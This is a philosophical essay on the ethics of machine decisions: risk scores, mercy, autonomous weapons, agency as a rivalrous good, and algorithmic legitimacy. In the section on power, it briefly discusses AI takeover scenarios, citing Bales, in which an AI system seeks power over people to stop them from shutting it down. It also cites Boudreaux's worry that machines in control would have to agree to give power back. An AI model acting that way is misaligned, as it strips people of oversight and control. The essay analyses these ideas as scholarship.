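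Whether people can reasonably endorse a system depends on four things: how reliable it is, whether it judges them on matters for which they are responsible, how high the stakes are, and whether it places an unfair extra burden on some of them. Rubel and colleagues illustrate these with IMPACT, a scoring system for teachers in Washington, DC. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and 5 per cent in 2011. The scores depended partly on pupils' test results, which vary with poverty, illness, a lack of air conditioning in the classroom and much else that a teacher cannot control. Teachers could reasonably have endorsed the same scores if the city had used them only as private feedback, because the stakes would have been low.

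The same test applies to risk scores in sentencing. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after consulting COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Loomis challenged its use, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016, ruling that judges could consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence.

Researchers associated with Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, put its accuracy at about 68 per cent. Rubel and colleagues call that moderately reliable, but they object more strongly to the program's use of factors for which a defendant is not responsible. Its questionnaire covers whether and when his parents separated, whether a parent or sibling was ever arrested, and whether his friends in the neighbourhood have been victims of crime. The stakes are also as high as they can be in Wisconsin, where prison is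 the harshest punishment. Northpointe itself warned against using COMPAS for sentencing. It designed the program for decisions such as how closely to supervise an offender and whether he needs drug treatment, and Rubel and colleagues think it more plausible that offenders could endorse those uses.

Loomis also complained that COMPAS took his sex into account. Rubel and colleagues side with the court on this, because men commit certain crimes more often and ignoring sex could exaggerate the risk that women pose. Race raises a harder problem. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same risk level reoffended at the same rate, whatever their race.

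Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that a tool labels 80 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants as high risk, and that in both groups the police later rearrest 80 per cent of those with the high-risk label and 20 per cent of the rest. The label then indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups, as Northpointe's standard requires. But of the 32 Black defendants who are not rearrested, 16, or half, had the high-risk label, compared with 4 of the 68 white defendants who are not rearrested, or about 6 per cent. When two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards.

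A critic might object to the criterion of responsibility, since people can reasonably accept some restrictions unrelated to fault. A traveller with a dangerous infection can accept quarantine, although she is not to blame for being ill. If jailing a defendant before trial is more like quarantine than punishment, a court may be able to justify using facts beyond his control. The criterion is more convincing for sentencing, where the court punishes the offender for what he did.

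Badly designed systems fail the test whether or not a human makes the final decision. A human judge sentenced Loomis, using COMPAS as decision support. A judge who gave him a longer sentence because his parents had separated would also fail the test, even without a computer. An accurate machine that relied only on his own conduct and burdened no group unfairly might pass. Rubel and colleagues therefore give strong grounds for objecting to many existing systems, but weaker grounds for objecting to machine decision-making as such.

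### Decisions without mercy

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic teaching, offers a religious version of the view. In a passage from Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo says that using AI is never a purely technical matter when it affects people's rights, opportunities, status and freedom. He warns that institutions may hand decisions about jobs, credit, public services and even reputations entirely to automated systems that do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness".

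His predecessor, Francis, had made a similar point in his 2024 World Day of Peace message, adding that algorithms should not take away a person's chance to change and leave the past behind. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity whatever their record, because God created them in his image.

The complaint about mercy could be about results or about motives. If the worry is that a man who defaulted on a loan at twenty will never get another, a bank could program its system to ignore defaults after five years. The system would then be more dependably lenient than many loan officers. But mercy ordinarily means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow, out of concern for him, and a system that follows a more generous rule has no such concern. An applicant who wants only the loan has no reason to care about the difference, but it is more likely to matter to someone asking for forgiveness,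 such as a prisoner who wants the parole board to believe that he has changed.

Mercy can also be unfair, because an official who makes exceptions out of compassion may feel it more readily for applicants who remind her of her own children. Leo's argument is a good reason for someone to have the power to make exceptions, but people who are refused one may reasonably ask why.

### Weapons that choose their targets

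The encyclical, as quoted by the news outlet Zeale, also warns that technology can make decisions about life and death in war "more rapid and impersonal". Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, had already made a similar secular argument.

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, admitted that autonomous weapons might have advantages over soldiers. They would not typically act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and they do not rape. But he thought it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, in which case no technical skill could justify it. He wanted a human being to make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality"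 and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He called on states to suspend work on the weapons, and states have since held talks on a possible treaty.

In a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the philosopher Peter Asaro based a similar conclusion on human rights. He argued that the rights to life and to due process create a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a person has determined in each case that the force is legitimate. A defendant could make a similar demand of a court that must follow a risk score, although someone wrongly jailed can still appeal, unlike someone who has been killed.

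In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, accepts that these weapons offend human dignity in several senses, but concludes that other weapons and technologies do too. Since the word "dignity" is also ambiguous, she advises opponents not to rely on it alone. They can also argue that the weapons may be unable to comply with the laws of war, for example by failing to tell soldiers from civilians, and that they could make wars more likely. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword concludes that autonomous weapons might indirectly diminish respect for dignity and the right to life, which is a claim about their effects on society rather than a wrong to each victim.

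Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that today's machines cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, because only moral agents have duties. Machines are subject instead to what they call "ought-to-be norms". A clock ought to show the right time, for example, but the duties belong to the people who make, sell and use it. This account helps to answer the objection that a bullet shows its victim no respect either, and that a man shot by a soldier is as dead as one killed by a drone that chose him itself. By the same reasoning, neither the bullet nor the drone disrespects its victim, and the possible wrongdoers are the soldier who fires the rifle and the commander who launches the drone. The two cases differ because the soldier has decided to kill a particular man, while the commander may not know that the drone's victim exists.

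That difference is real, but it does not separate autonomous weapons from all others. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates may know nothing about the people there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. Heyns accepted the comparison with mines and said that the lack of human deliberation was among the reasons for banning them. A consistent defender of the dignity argument can therefore condemn mines and some kinds of shelling too. But the defender also has to justify the argument to civilians who would survive only if an autonomous weapon replaced a less accurate human crew. Few of them seem likely to choose a greater chance of dying in return for a human decision.

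### Whether dignity adds anything

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin attacked the idea of dignity itself in a 2003 editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of respect for persons or for their autonomy. When people demand a "death with dignity", for instance, they mostly mean that patients should be able to refuse treatment that would prolong their dying. She thought medical ethics could drop the word without losing anything.

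Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, reply to sceptics about dignity by asking whether a sceptic could rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of his skin colour. He will say no, and they think any sufficient reason he gives will amount to an appeal to his own dignity. The argument is aimed at someone who denies that dignity exists, but even he could answer that he wants to live and that skin colour is no reason to kill anyone. Macklin can answer more easily, because she agrees that nobody may treat people like that and says that "respect for persons" already explains why.

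A better reply to Macklin is that respecting someone's dignity sometimes requires something different from respecting their autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe autonomy as an important part of human dignity but not the whole of it. In the early 1990s a Frenchman with dwarfism, Manuel Wackenheim, earned a living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto a mattress. When the town of Morsang-sur-Orge banned the show, he went to court to keep his job. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the ban on the grounds that the spectacle violated human dignity, even though he had consented to it. Dignity gave the court a reason for the ban that respect for his autonomy could not have given. It is less clear that the ruling was a good one, since he lost work he wanted.

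If dignity means only respect for autonomy, it does little to support the weapons argument, because death ends a soldier's autonomy whoever or whatever makes the decision. The argument must rely on respect for persons in a wider sense. Susienka's already does, because recognition respect is a kind of respect for persons. The first three steps of her argument do not mention dignity, and she could delete the word from the fourth and still conclude that the institution has denied someone the respect it owes him, so Macklin's criticism affects her wording more than her reasoning.

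### Indifferent clerks and biased judges

Many human decision-makers fall well short of the conscientious judge in Susienka's argument. A clerk who turns down a benefit claim while watching the clock does not bear the moral weight of the decision. Defenders of human decisions can reply that the clerk has a duty to pay attention, and that the applicant can reproach her for failing in it and perhaps change her mind. Reproaching a machine for not caring would make no sense. But being able to reproach the clerk is worth little to the applicant if she ignores him, and he might reasonably prefer a system that got his claim right.

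Susienka's premises imply that the indifferent clerk wrongs him too, so a right to a human decision ensures only that someone is in a position to show respect. The premises also count against some rules that involve no computer. If a legislature fixes a sentence of ten years for an offence and leaves the judge no discretion, nobody decides that ten years is right for a particular offender.

A harder case is a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences because he thinks less of them. He may take each sentence seriously and accept responsibility for it, but he denies that the defendants are his equals. Orwat reports that German constitutional scholars regard some forms of discrimination, including racial discrimination, as direct violations of human dignity. A machine feels no contempt for anyone, so if it were impartial, a Black defendant could well find it less insulting to be sentenced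 by the machine than by this judge.

One reply is that real machines may not be impartial. They learn from human records, and Orwat describes how errors can reinforce themselves when a system's predictions influence the data from which it later learns. If a program sends more police to one district, for example, they will make more arrests there, and the program may treat those arrests as evidence that its prediction was right. This is a good reason to distrust many systems, but it does not apply to the impartial machine in the example.

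Susienka replies instead with a worry that turning to machines because people are unfair means giving up on making people fairer. That may be a sound warning to a society, but it does little to help a defendant whose trial is tomorrow. Contempt is probably a worse wrong than the absence of recognition, and if so, an impartial machine's decision would wrong him less than a biased judge's.

She partly accepts this. She says people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to prevent them from having one. But if defendants can waive a human decision, a court wrongs them mainly by imposing the machine on them, and the complaint becomes one about their autonomy, much as Macklin would expect. A stricter defender of dignity could refuse to let them waive it, as the French court refused Wackenheim, but would then have to argue that facing a biased judge is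 for the defendant's own good.

### If the machine can explain itself

Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that people also have a claim to information about the systems that judge them. One of their cases concerns Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail could not speak, walk or care for himself after an accident in 2015. She wanted him to move in with her, so the manager of her apartment complex had a screening program called CrimSAFE check him. It reported a disqualifying criminal record, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the report gave no details of the record, so neither his mother nor the manager knew what there was to contest.

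Rubel and colleagues consider the lack of information a separate wrong from the loss of the home. People need such information to act on their values. They also need it for what Rubel and colleagues call cognitive agency, the ability to understand their situation and form their own attitudes to it. People's claim to information can be outweighed, and it does not cover everything that might matter to their lives.

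A machine that explained itself well could satisfy this claim. If it had given Arroyo its reasons in plain language, let her correct the record and then reconsidered her case, it would have treated her better than the human manager, who simply accepted the report. An explanation would not excuse bad reasons, however. If COMPAS had shown Loomis that his parents' separation raised his score, he would have understood his complaint better but would still have had grounds for it. A machine that relied on good reasons and explained them could answer most of Rubel and colleagues' objections, as well as the complaint about statistics.

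Susienka's argument still holds even if a machine can explain its decisions, because explaining a decision is different from taking responsibility for it. A machine might explain flawlessly to a defendant why he should go to prison, but if he asked whether anyone had considered what this would do to him and still thought it right, the honest answer would be no. Leo's concern about mercy still holds for a similar reason. Both arguments depend on the machine not being a moral agent, however well it talks, and they would be considerably weaker if it had self-consciousness and concern for others.

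Susienka's argument also has quite modest requirements. A judge could read the machine's explanation, check it against the file, hear the defendant and adopt the reasoning as her own. As long as she could realistically refuse the machine's recommendation, it would only support her decision, and she would bear the weight of the sentence.

Suppose two men receive the same correct sentence with the same explanation over a video link, one from a judge and the other from a machine that he believes is a judge, and he never learns otherwise. Susienka must say that the court has wronged the second man. Part of the wrong is deception, but she must also hold that he would have a complaint even if the court had told him about the machine. Her position is coherent, because people can be wronged in ways that make no difference to what happens to them, as when a friend reads their diary and never mentions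 it. But the complaint is small compared with wrongful imprisonment, and if machines made noticeably fewer mistakes than judges, it would be hard to justify the extra wrongful sentences from judges by the respect they show.

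## The view that agency is a rivalrous good

Susienka and Leo XIV object to machine decisions because machines lack qualities such as self-consciousness or mercy. Another argument would apply even to a machine with every such quality. Only one party can have the final say on a decision, so when a machine has it, no person does. On this view, agency is a rivalrous good, meaning that whatever one party takes, the others can't have.

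The term comes from economics, and writers on AI usually make the claim in other words. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, for example, warned in 2019 that the growth of artificial autonomy may undermine human autonomy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a risk and traces it partly to people delegating key decisions to AI systems.

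### Rivalry, fixed totals and rank

Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. In a 1954 article on public spending, Paul Samuelson described the opposite, a good that one person can consume without reducing anyone else's consumption. A sandwich is rivalrous, but a radio programme is not, because a new listener takes nothing from the others.

Rivalry is easy to confuse with zero-sum situations and positional goods. A situation is zero-sum if one party's gains always equal the other parties' losses, as in a poker game among friends. Sandwiches are rivalrous but not zero-sum, because people can make more. A good is positional if its worth depends on how one's share compares with other people's, an idea that the economist Fred Hirsch developed in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A university degree is partly positional, since it helps a job applicant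 less once all the other applicants have one.

The rivalry claim about agency is that people do not have the final say on a question when a machine has it. The zero-sum claim, which is much harder to defend, is that the world contains a fixed amount of agency, so machines can gain only what people lose. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that anyone who calls power zero-sum may have to show that one party gains the same thing the other loses, or find a common measure for gains and losses. Nobody has a unit for measuring agency, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1 only as conceptual shorthand. Everyone can also lose agency at once. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* gives the example of nations locked in an arms race that none of them wanted.

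The positional claim is that the ability to decide is worth less to people when others can decide faster or better. Suppose a family takes an evening to think about buying a flat and loses it to someone whose program makes an offer within a second. The family can decide as well as before, but that ability is less useful to them. If every buyer then gets such a program, none of them has an advantage, but they still can't take an evening to think without risking the flat.

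### The argument step by step

The argument from rivalry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each particular decision has one final say.
2. If a machine has the final say on a decision, no person has it.
3. Having the final say on decisions is part of people's agency.
4. Therefore, whenever people transfer a final say to a machine, they have less agency than before.

The premises are fairly hard to dispute. The first is compatible with joint decisions. If a couple must agree before they can sell their house, the final say belongs to the two of them together. The second premise follows from what it means for a machine to decide, and few people would deny the third.

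However, the conclusion does not follow. A woman with type 1 diabetes may once have had to work out her own insulin doses day and night. Some modern pumps measure her blood sugar every few minutes and adjust the background dose themselves. She has given up many small decisions, but she can now sleep through the night, and she may find it easier to run long distances or take a job with irregular hours. All three premises are true of her, yet she probably has more agency than before. The premises establish only that she has less say over her background dose. To show that she has less agency overall, the argument needs a further premise that nothing she gained makes up for the loss, which is true of only some machines.

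The argument also treats "people" as a single party, but the final say is just as rivalrous between two people as between a person and a machine. If a program takes over the shift rota from a manager who used it to punish staff he disliked, the manager loses the final say but his staff lose nothing. Someone who still objects to the program needs a separate reason why a person, even this manager, should have the final say. Bales similarly says that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is different from the loss of democratic control.

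Some machine decisions take no agency from anyone, because no person made them before. For example, an advertising program chooses within a fraction of a second which advertisement each visitor to a website will see. Newspapers used to choose advertisements for their whole readership, and nobody chose one for each reader.

### Counting who can decide

The most exact version of the claim concerns group decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at the research institute RAND.

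Moon and Boudreaux's basic concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a panel of five people allocates public housing by majority vote. Any three members can decide together, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. The city then starts replacing members with machines:

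| Machines on the panel | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first machine takes a fifth of the seats but eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two machines, people are still a majority, but they can decide without a machine's vote only if all three agree. Three machines can decide everything without the two remaining people, who can decide nothing by themselves. The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so their size alone doesn't show this change.

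The count can also understate the machines' influence. If the two machines on a panel are copies of the same program and always vote alike, they decide the outcome whenever the three people disagree, which happens in six of the eight ways the people can vote on a yes-or-no question.

Moon and Boudreaux think AI can reduce human agency in three ways. In AI enfranchisement, machines gain decision-making power, as when they replace members of the panel. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the city abolished two seats because software now did most of the work, any two of the remaining three people could decide, and the number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three. In AI agenda control, machines influence which options people consider. If a program picked twenty of 300 applicants for five human members to discuss, no group of members could give a home to any of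 the other 280. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as the most subtle of the three because people would not know about the options they had lost. A researcher who counted only votes on the panel would also miss it.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, a term *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses in a neighbouring field. This end state need not involve machines. An absolute king is a coalition of this kind. So is a jury that must be unanimous, because only all twelve jurors together can reach a verdict, yet nobody would say that the jurors had lost their agency. The end state is alarming only when the coalition excludes most of the people who ought to make the decision, so who belongs to the coalition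 matters more than the fact that it is the only one.

The mathematics alone doesn't show that people could never get their power back, since a city council can vote to put people back on its housing panel. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why regaining power might become difficult. Machines in control would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. He would therefore track trends such as how often people override a machine's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend setting a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions and testing whether an organisation could return to human decision-making.

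Their model gives the rivalry claim its clearest support, because on a panel of fixed size a machine can take a seat only if a person does not have it. The fixed size also means the model cannot account for what people gain elsewhere. Boudreaux himself says his own agency has grown in many ways with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations. He lays out his own ideas before consulting an AI model because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

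### Machines that do what people want

The RAND model concerns machines that make decisions or shape the options. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that people could also lose agency to machines that only make truthful recommendations and never force anyone. Their argument concerns "intent-aligned" systems, which recommend the action they predict a person will rate most highly, given her goal. Many AI safety researchers have treated this kind of alignment as the standard for a safe system.

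Mitelut and colleagues define agency by looking at the future. A person has agency so far as she will have goals to choose from that would contribute to her well-being and that she could achieve. In their simplest formula, each goal *g* has a value *f(g)*, which reflects both how much good it would do her and how able she is to achieve it, and her agency *F* is the sum:

*F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)*

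Suppose Ines could become a chemist or a pianist, and each goal has a value of 5, so her agency, the sum of the two, is 10. A study app steers her towards chemistry, raising the value of that goal to 9 and lowering the value of music to 3. Her agency is now 12, even though one of her goals has lost value. To guard against this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the reduced value of any such goal by a penalty weight. If the weight is zero, music adds nothing to the total, and Ines's agency falls to 9.

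The penalty has no effect when a goal is lost completely, because the weight multiplies what is left of the goal. If the app raised chemistry to 12 and made a career in music impossible, Ines's score would be 12 whatever the weight. Mitelut and colleagues introduced the penalty so that large gains in some goals could not justify the complete loss of others. A penalty on the size of the loss would serve that purpose better.

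Their main argument, which does not depend on the formula, gives three reasons why a system that aims to satisfy people's intentions may reduce their agency. First, such a system looks for actions people will approve of, and people are poor at noticing when they are losing control because they can feel in control when they are not. Second, the goals people give a system rarely include keeping other options open, for themselves or for others. Third, people with simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy, so a system can score well by narrowing what people want. For example, Ines might rate the app very highly because it had left her wanting only to do chemistry.

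Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which learning systems recommended actions. They report that small random biases could grow through repeated interaction, and that the systems could drastically change a simulated person's values even when other things in her life had ten to a hundred times more influence. The simulations illustrate how this might happen but are not evidence that it is happening to real people.

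If the argument is right, it supports the conclusion that people can lose agency without anyone else gaining it, which is different from rivalry. When Ines gives up the piano, neither the app nor anyone else gains the option she has lost. Mitelut and colleagues stress that people could lose agency even if no AI system sought power. "Deplete" is a good word for this because it describes a loss without implying a matching gain.

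They want AI systems to evaluate how each action would affect people's future agency, separately from how well it achieves the goal, and they think machines will increasingly have to do this because the calculations are beyond people. Oddly, this remedy would give machines a large say in which losses of agency were acceptable. The paper even allows that a truly safe AI that chose people's goals for them might promote their well-being better than one that pursued the goals they had chosen. Anyone who shares Mill's or Raz's view would ask what such a system left for people to do.

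### More automation without less control

Prunkl denies that human autonomy and machine "autonomy" are inherently in competition. In her example, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. Prunkl thinks Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he buys. In Prunkl's view, delegating a task does not mean giving up autonomy as long as it is voluntary and rests on informed consent, and almost the same reasoning applies to delegating one to an AI system.

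She then considers a harder version, in which Sarah has no time to shop and has to ask John. People already depend on electricity, fire and one another, so if dependence alone destroyed autonomy, hardly anyone would have it. She judges dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible. She accepts that AI systems can damage people's autonomy, and that the risks may grow as more systems come into use. But she thinks the damage comes mainly from how people use the systems, the context and the unpredictability of some systems, rather than from the fact that they work without supervision.

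Sarah did lose the final say over which cheese ended up in her fridge. Prunkl can grant this because she treats autonomy as a capacity, not as the number of decisions a person makes. The example is therefore a good objection to the claim that any transfer of decisions reduces autonomy, but not to the narrower claim that only one person could choose the cheese. The objection also depends on Sarah having asked for help. A flatmate who has to eat what John buys and was never consulted has not delegated anything, and neither have defendants whose court adopts a scoring system.

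The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a related argument about design. Engineers have often described automation with a single scale, such as the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. At one end a person does everything, and at the other the computer decides everything and ignores the person. On a scale like this, more automation means less human control by definition. In his 2020 article *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman replaced it with two separate dimensions, which allow four combinations:

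- low automation and low human control, as with a clock or a mousetrap;
- low automation and high human control, as with a bicycle or a piano;
- high automation and low human control, as with an airbag, which has to inflate before anyone could react;
- high automation and high human control, as with a digital camera.

A digital camera focuses, sets the exposure and corrects for a shaking hand. The photographer still picks the subject and the moment, and she can preview the picture and retake it. She may have more control over the result than someone with a manual camera who doesn't know how to use it.

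In the camera example, the rivalry remains only over details. Either the software or the photographer sets the exposure for a particular picture, and she can take over if she cares about it. Chai and Railton give a similar reason for wanting machines that choose their own means. The passenger in a driverless taxi sets the destination and the car works out how to get there. The taxi would be no use to the public if passengers had to specify its every movement, and it must avoid accidents when there is no time to consult anyone.

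This division works because the passenger rarely cares which lane the car takes. It works less well where the means matter as much as the end. If a court set the goal of preventing crime before trial and left the means to a machine, the machine would decide which people to jail.

### Power over people and power to act

Bales explains more clearly what goes wrong in the rivalry argument. He asks whether an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, would leave people with less power. The quick argument is that whenever one party gains power another loses it, so people will be among the losers if AI systems become powerful. Bales replies that "power" has two meanings here.

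Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. It can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs a team with the players' consent and for their good. When it is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination, and one party can dominate only if another is dominated. Power-to is the ability to do a wide range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and patients gain it by becoming healthy. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, which is a reason to seek power-to. The quick argument therefore applies a fact about power-over to power-to.

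The argument about agency can contain the same mistake. Like power-over, having the final say on a matter excludes others from having it, but much of what people value in agency is power-to. When the pump takes over a woman's background dose, the final say over that dose passes from her to the pump, but her power-to increases.

Bales still sees some reason for concern. An AI system with goals of its own might seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. How much people would lose depends partly on the system's goals. A system whose goals covered long periods and vast resources would have more reason to control civilisation than one asked to assess a single share purchase.

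He also gives two reasons for doubt. A system that is too weak could not control people, and a very strong one might have nothing to gain from their work and little to fear from them, so the danger may exist only at intermediate levels of power. A system that wanted human labour might also find it safer to pay for it than to use force, as countries often do better by trading than by fighting. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

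### What is scarce and what is not

The final say on a particular matter is rivalrous, and so is a seat on a panel of fixed size. Skill and knowledge are not rivalrous, since a program can learn to read X-rays without any radiologist forgetting how. But people can lose a non-rivalrous good if they stop producing it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, people need both general knowledge, which their community shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances to decide well. When they make an effort to learn for themselves, they also add to the shared knowledge. An AI agent that gives good advice makes that effort less worthwhile, so the shared knowledge shrinks. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary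 of the research, explains that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, while in the model very accurate AI does more harm than good. The loss occurs because people make less effort to learn, not because the agent takes knowledge from them, so a community that kept up its learning by other means could avoid it.

The number of things a person can do is not rivalrous either, since Boudreaux did not stop anyone else from writing apps when he began writing them. The means of doing things often are, because land, electricity and computing power that one party uses are not available to others. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, takes this to an extreme by describing advanced AIs as a rival species that would compete with humanity for the matter in the reachable universe. It predicts that people will probably end up with a tiny share, but maintains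 that their decisions could remain their own, just as people obey the laws of physics without being coerced by them. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI in charge of humanity's resources could change its plans for people, which the laws of physics cannot do. But it does distinguish having few resources from having no say over one's life.

If people and AI cannot both have the final say on a decision, people have to choose which decisions to keep. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes dividing them by risk. AI would have full authority over routine tasks such as data entry, while people could reject or alter its outputs on crucial matters, especially those involving safety and social justice.

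People can also keep the final say on who decides. Sarah can do her own shopping next week, and a court can repeal the rule that made a score binding, although neither can change what has already happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* relies on this distinction when it defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. A society could therefore delegate a great deal at one time without being permanently disempowered. But the right to take a decision back is of little use if no one in the society can still make that decision.

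### Whether the machine is a rival

Rivalry requires at least two parties who could use the same thing, and it is not obvious that a machine is one of them. The court's scoring system has no interest in whom the court jails. When its score became binding, the officials who set the cut-off gained a great deal of influence over who went to jail, because they had decided in advance for everyone, without seeing any defendants. The judge's rivals were these officials, and the scoring system was how her power passed to them.

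Several writers who worry about AI and agency have this kind of transfer in mind. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagines people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, whose owners gain influence as a result. Tech Policy Press' *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* distinguishes how capable an AI agent is from whom it serves. It warns that an agent that has to balance many parties' interests may favor the platform that runs it over its user, and it looks to the duties of loyalty and care that lawyers and trustees owe their clients for remedies. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an article about people gradually losing influence over society as machines replace them, doubts that this would happen if each system did what its designers intended. The commenter worries more about some people using AI to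 gain far more power than others.

A machine that serves its user faithfully may still favour some of her wishes over others. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, borrows an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated a person as several decision-makers who share a body but do not always want the same thing. A woman might tell a program on Sunday to block shopping sites after midnight, then want it to let her in on Tuesday. If the program refuses, it helps the self who gave the instruction and frustrates the one who now wants to shop. Schrage argues that every delegated action strengthens some human capacities and weakens others. The program might strengthen her ability to keep to a budget but weaken her ability to resist temptation without help.

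A machine would itself be a rival if it pursued goals other than its user's and had the final say on matters affecting her, as in the takeovers that Bales considers. Until then, people compete mostly with each other, and a person who loses a decision to a machine has reason to ask who chose the machine, who set its goals and who can change them.

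## The view that people should govern themselves and not be governed by machines

When a court makes a risk score binding, it also affects people who will never stand trial, because judges rule in the name of the public and apply laws written by a legislature that the public elects. Some philosophers hold that the public loses when machines take over such decisions, even if the judge welcomes the change and every defendant gets the right result. They argue that citizens ought to govern themselves, and can't do so if they can neither understand nor change the decisions that bind them.

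### Accurate but illegitimate

The legal philosopher John Danaher gave this complaint its best-known form in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He takes the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh and uses it for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. He means the word to be neutral. By this definition, a tax office that lets a program choose which returns to audit is already partly an algocracy.

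Danaher's argument concerns legitimacy, which a public decision process must have to coerce people rightfully. Some philosophers think good results are enough for legitimacy. Others look for virtues that don't depend on results, such as letting the people affected understand the process and contribute to it. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could legitimately allow cruelty to witnesses whenever it made verdicts more accurate.

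He adapts a worry raised by the philosopher David Estlund. If good results make decisions legitimate, and some people are better than others at finding them, then it seems those people should rule. Estlund calls this epistocracy, and he rejects it partly because the experts' reasons may be incomprehensible to everyone else. Danaher makes a parallel argument about machines:

1. A legitimate decision process must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
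2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse. People traditionally shelved books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system puts each item wherever there is room and records the location. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without it.

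Danaher says citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax program uses to pick out likely evaders, though not every detail of how it works. Knowing what the program does would not be enough. Secrecy laws protect many programs, and it is often impossible to tell why a program that learns from data produced a particular result. Programmers also build new programs on top of old ones, until hardly anybody understands the whole. If only specialists could review such a system, the public would have to trust them, which raises Estlund's problem again.

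Still, Danaher does not want governments to dismantle these systems, which can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they can also protect minorities from officials' prejudices. Chomanski also takes the threat seriously in *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (2022), but argues that governments have good reasons to rely on algorithmic decision support.

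The first premise is demanding, because few citizens could explain how their government calculates pensions, and that hardly makes pensions illegitimate. Danaher could answer that journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians can work out the calculation and explain it to everyone else. But that answer relies on specialists, so the complaint is strongest against systems that nobody outside the government or the supplier can examine.

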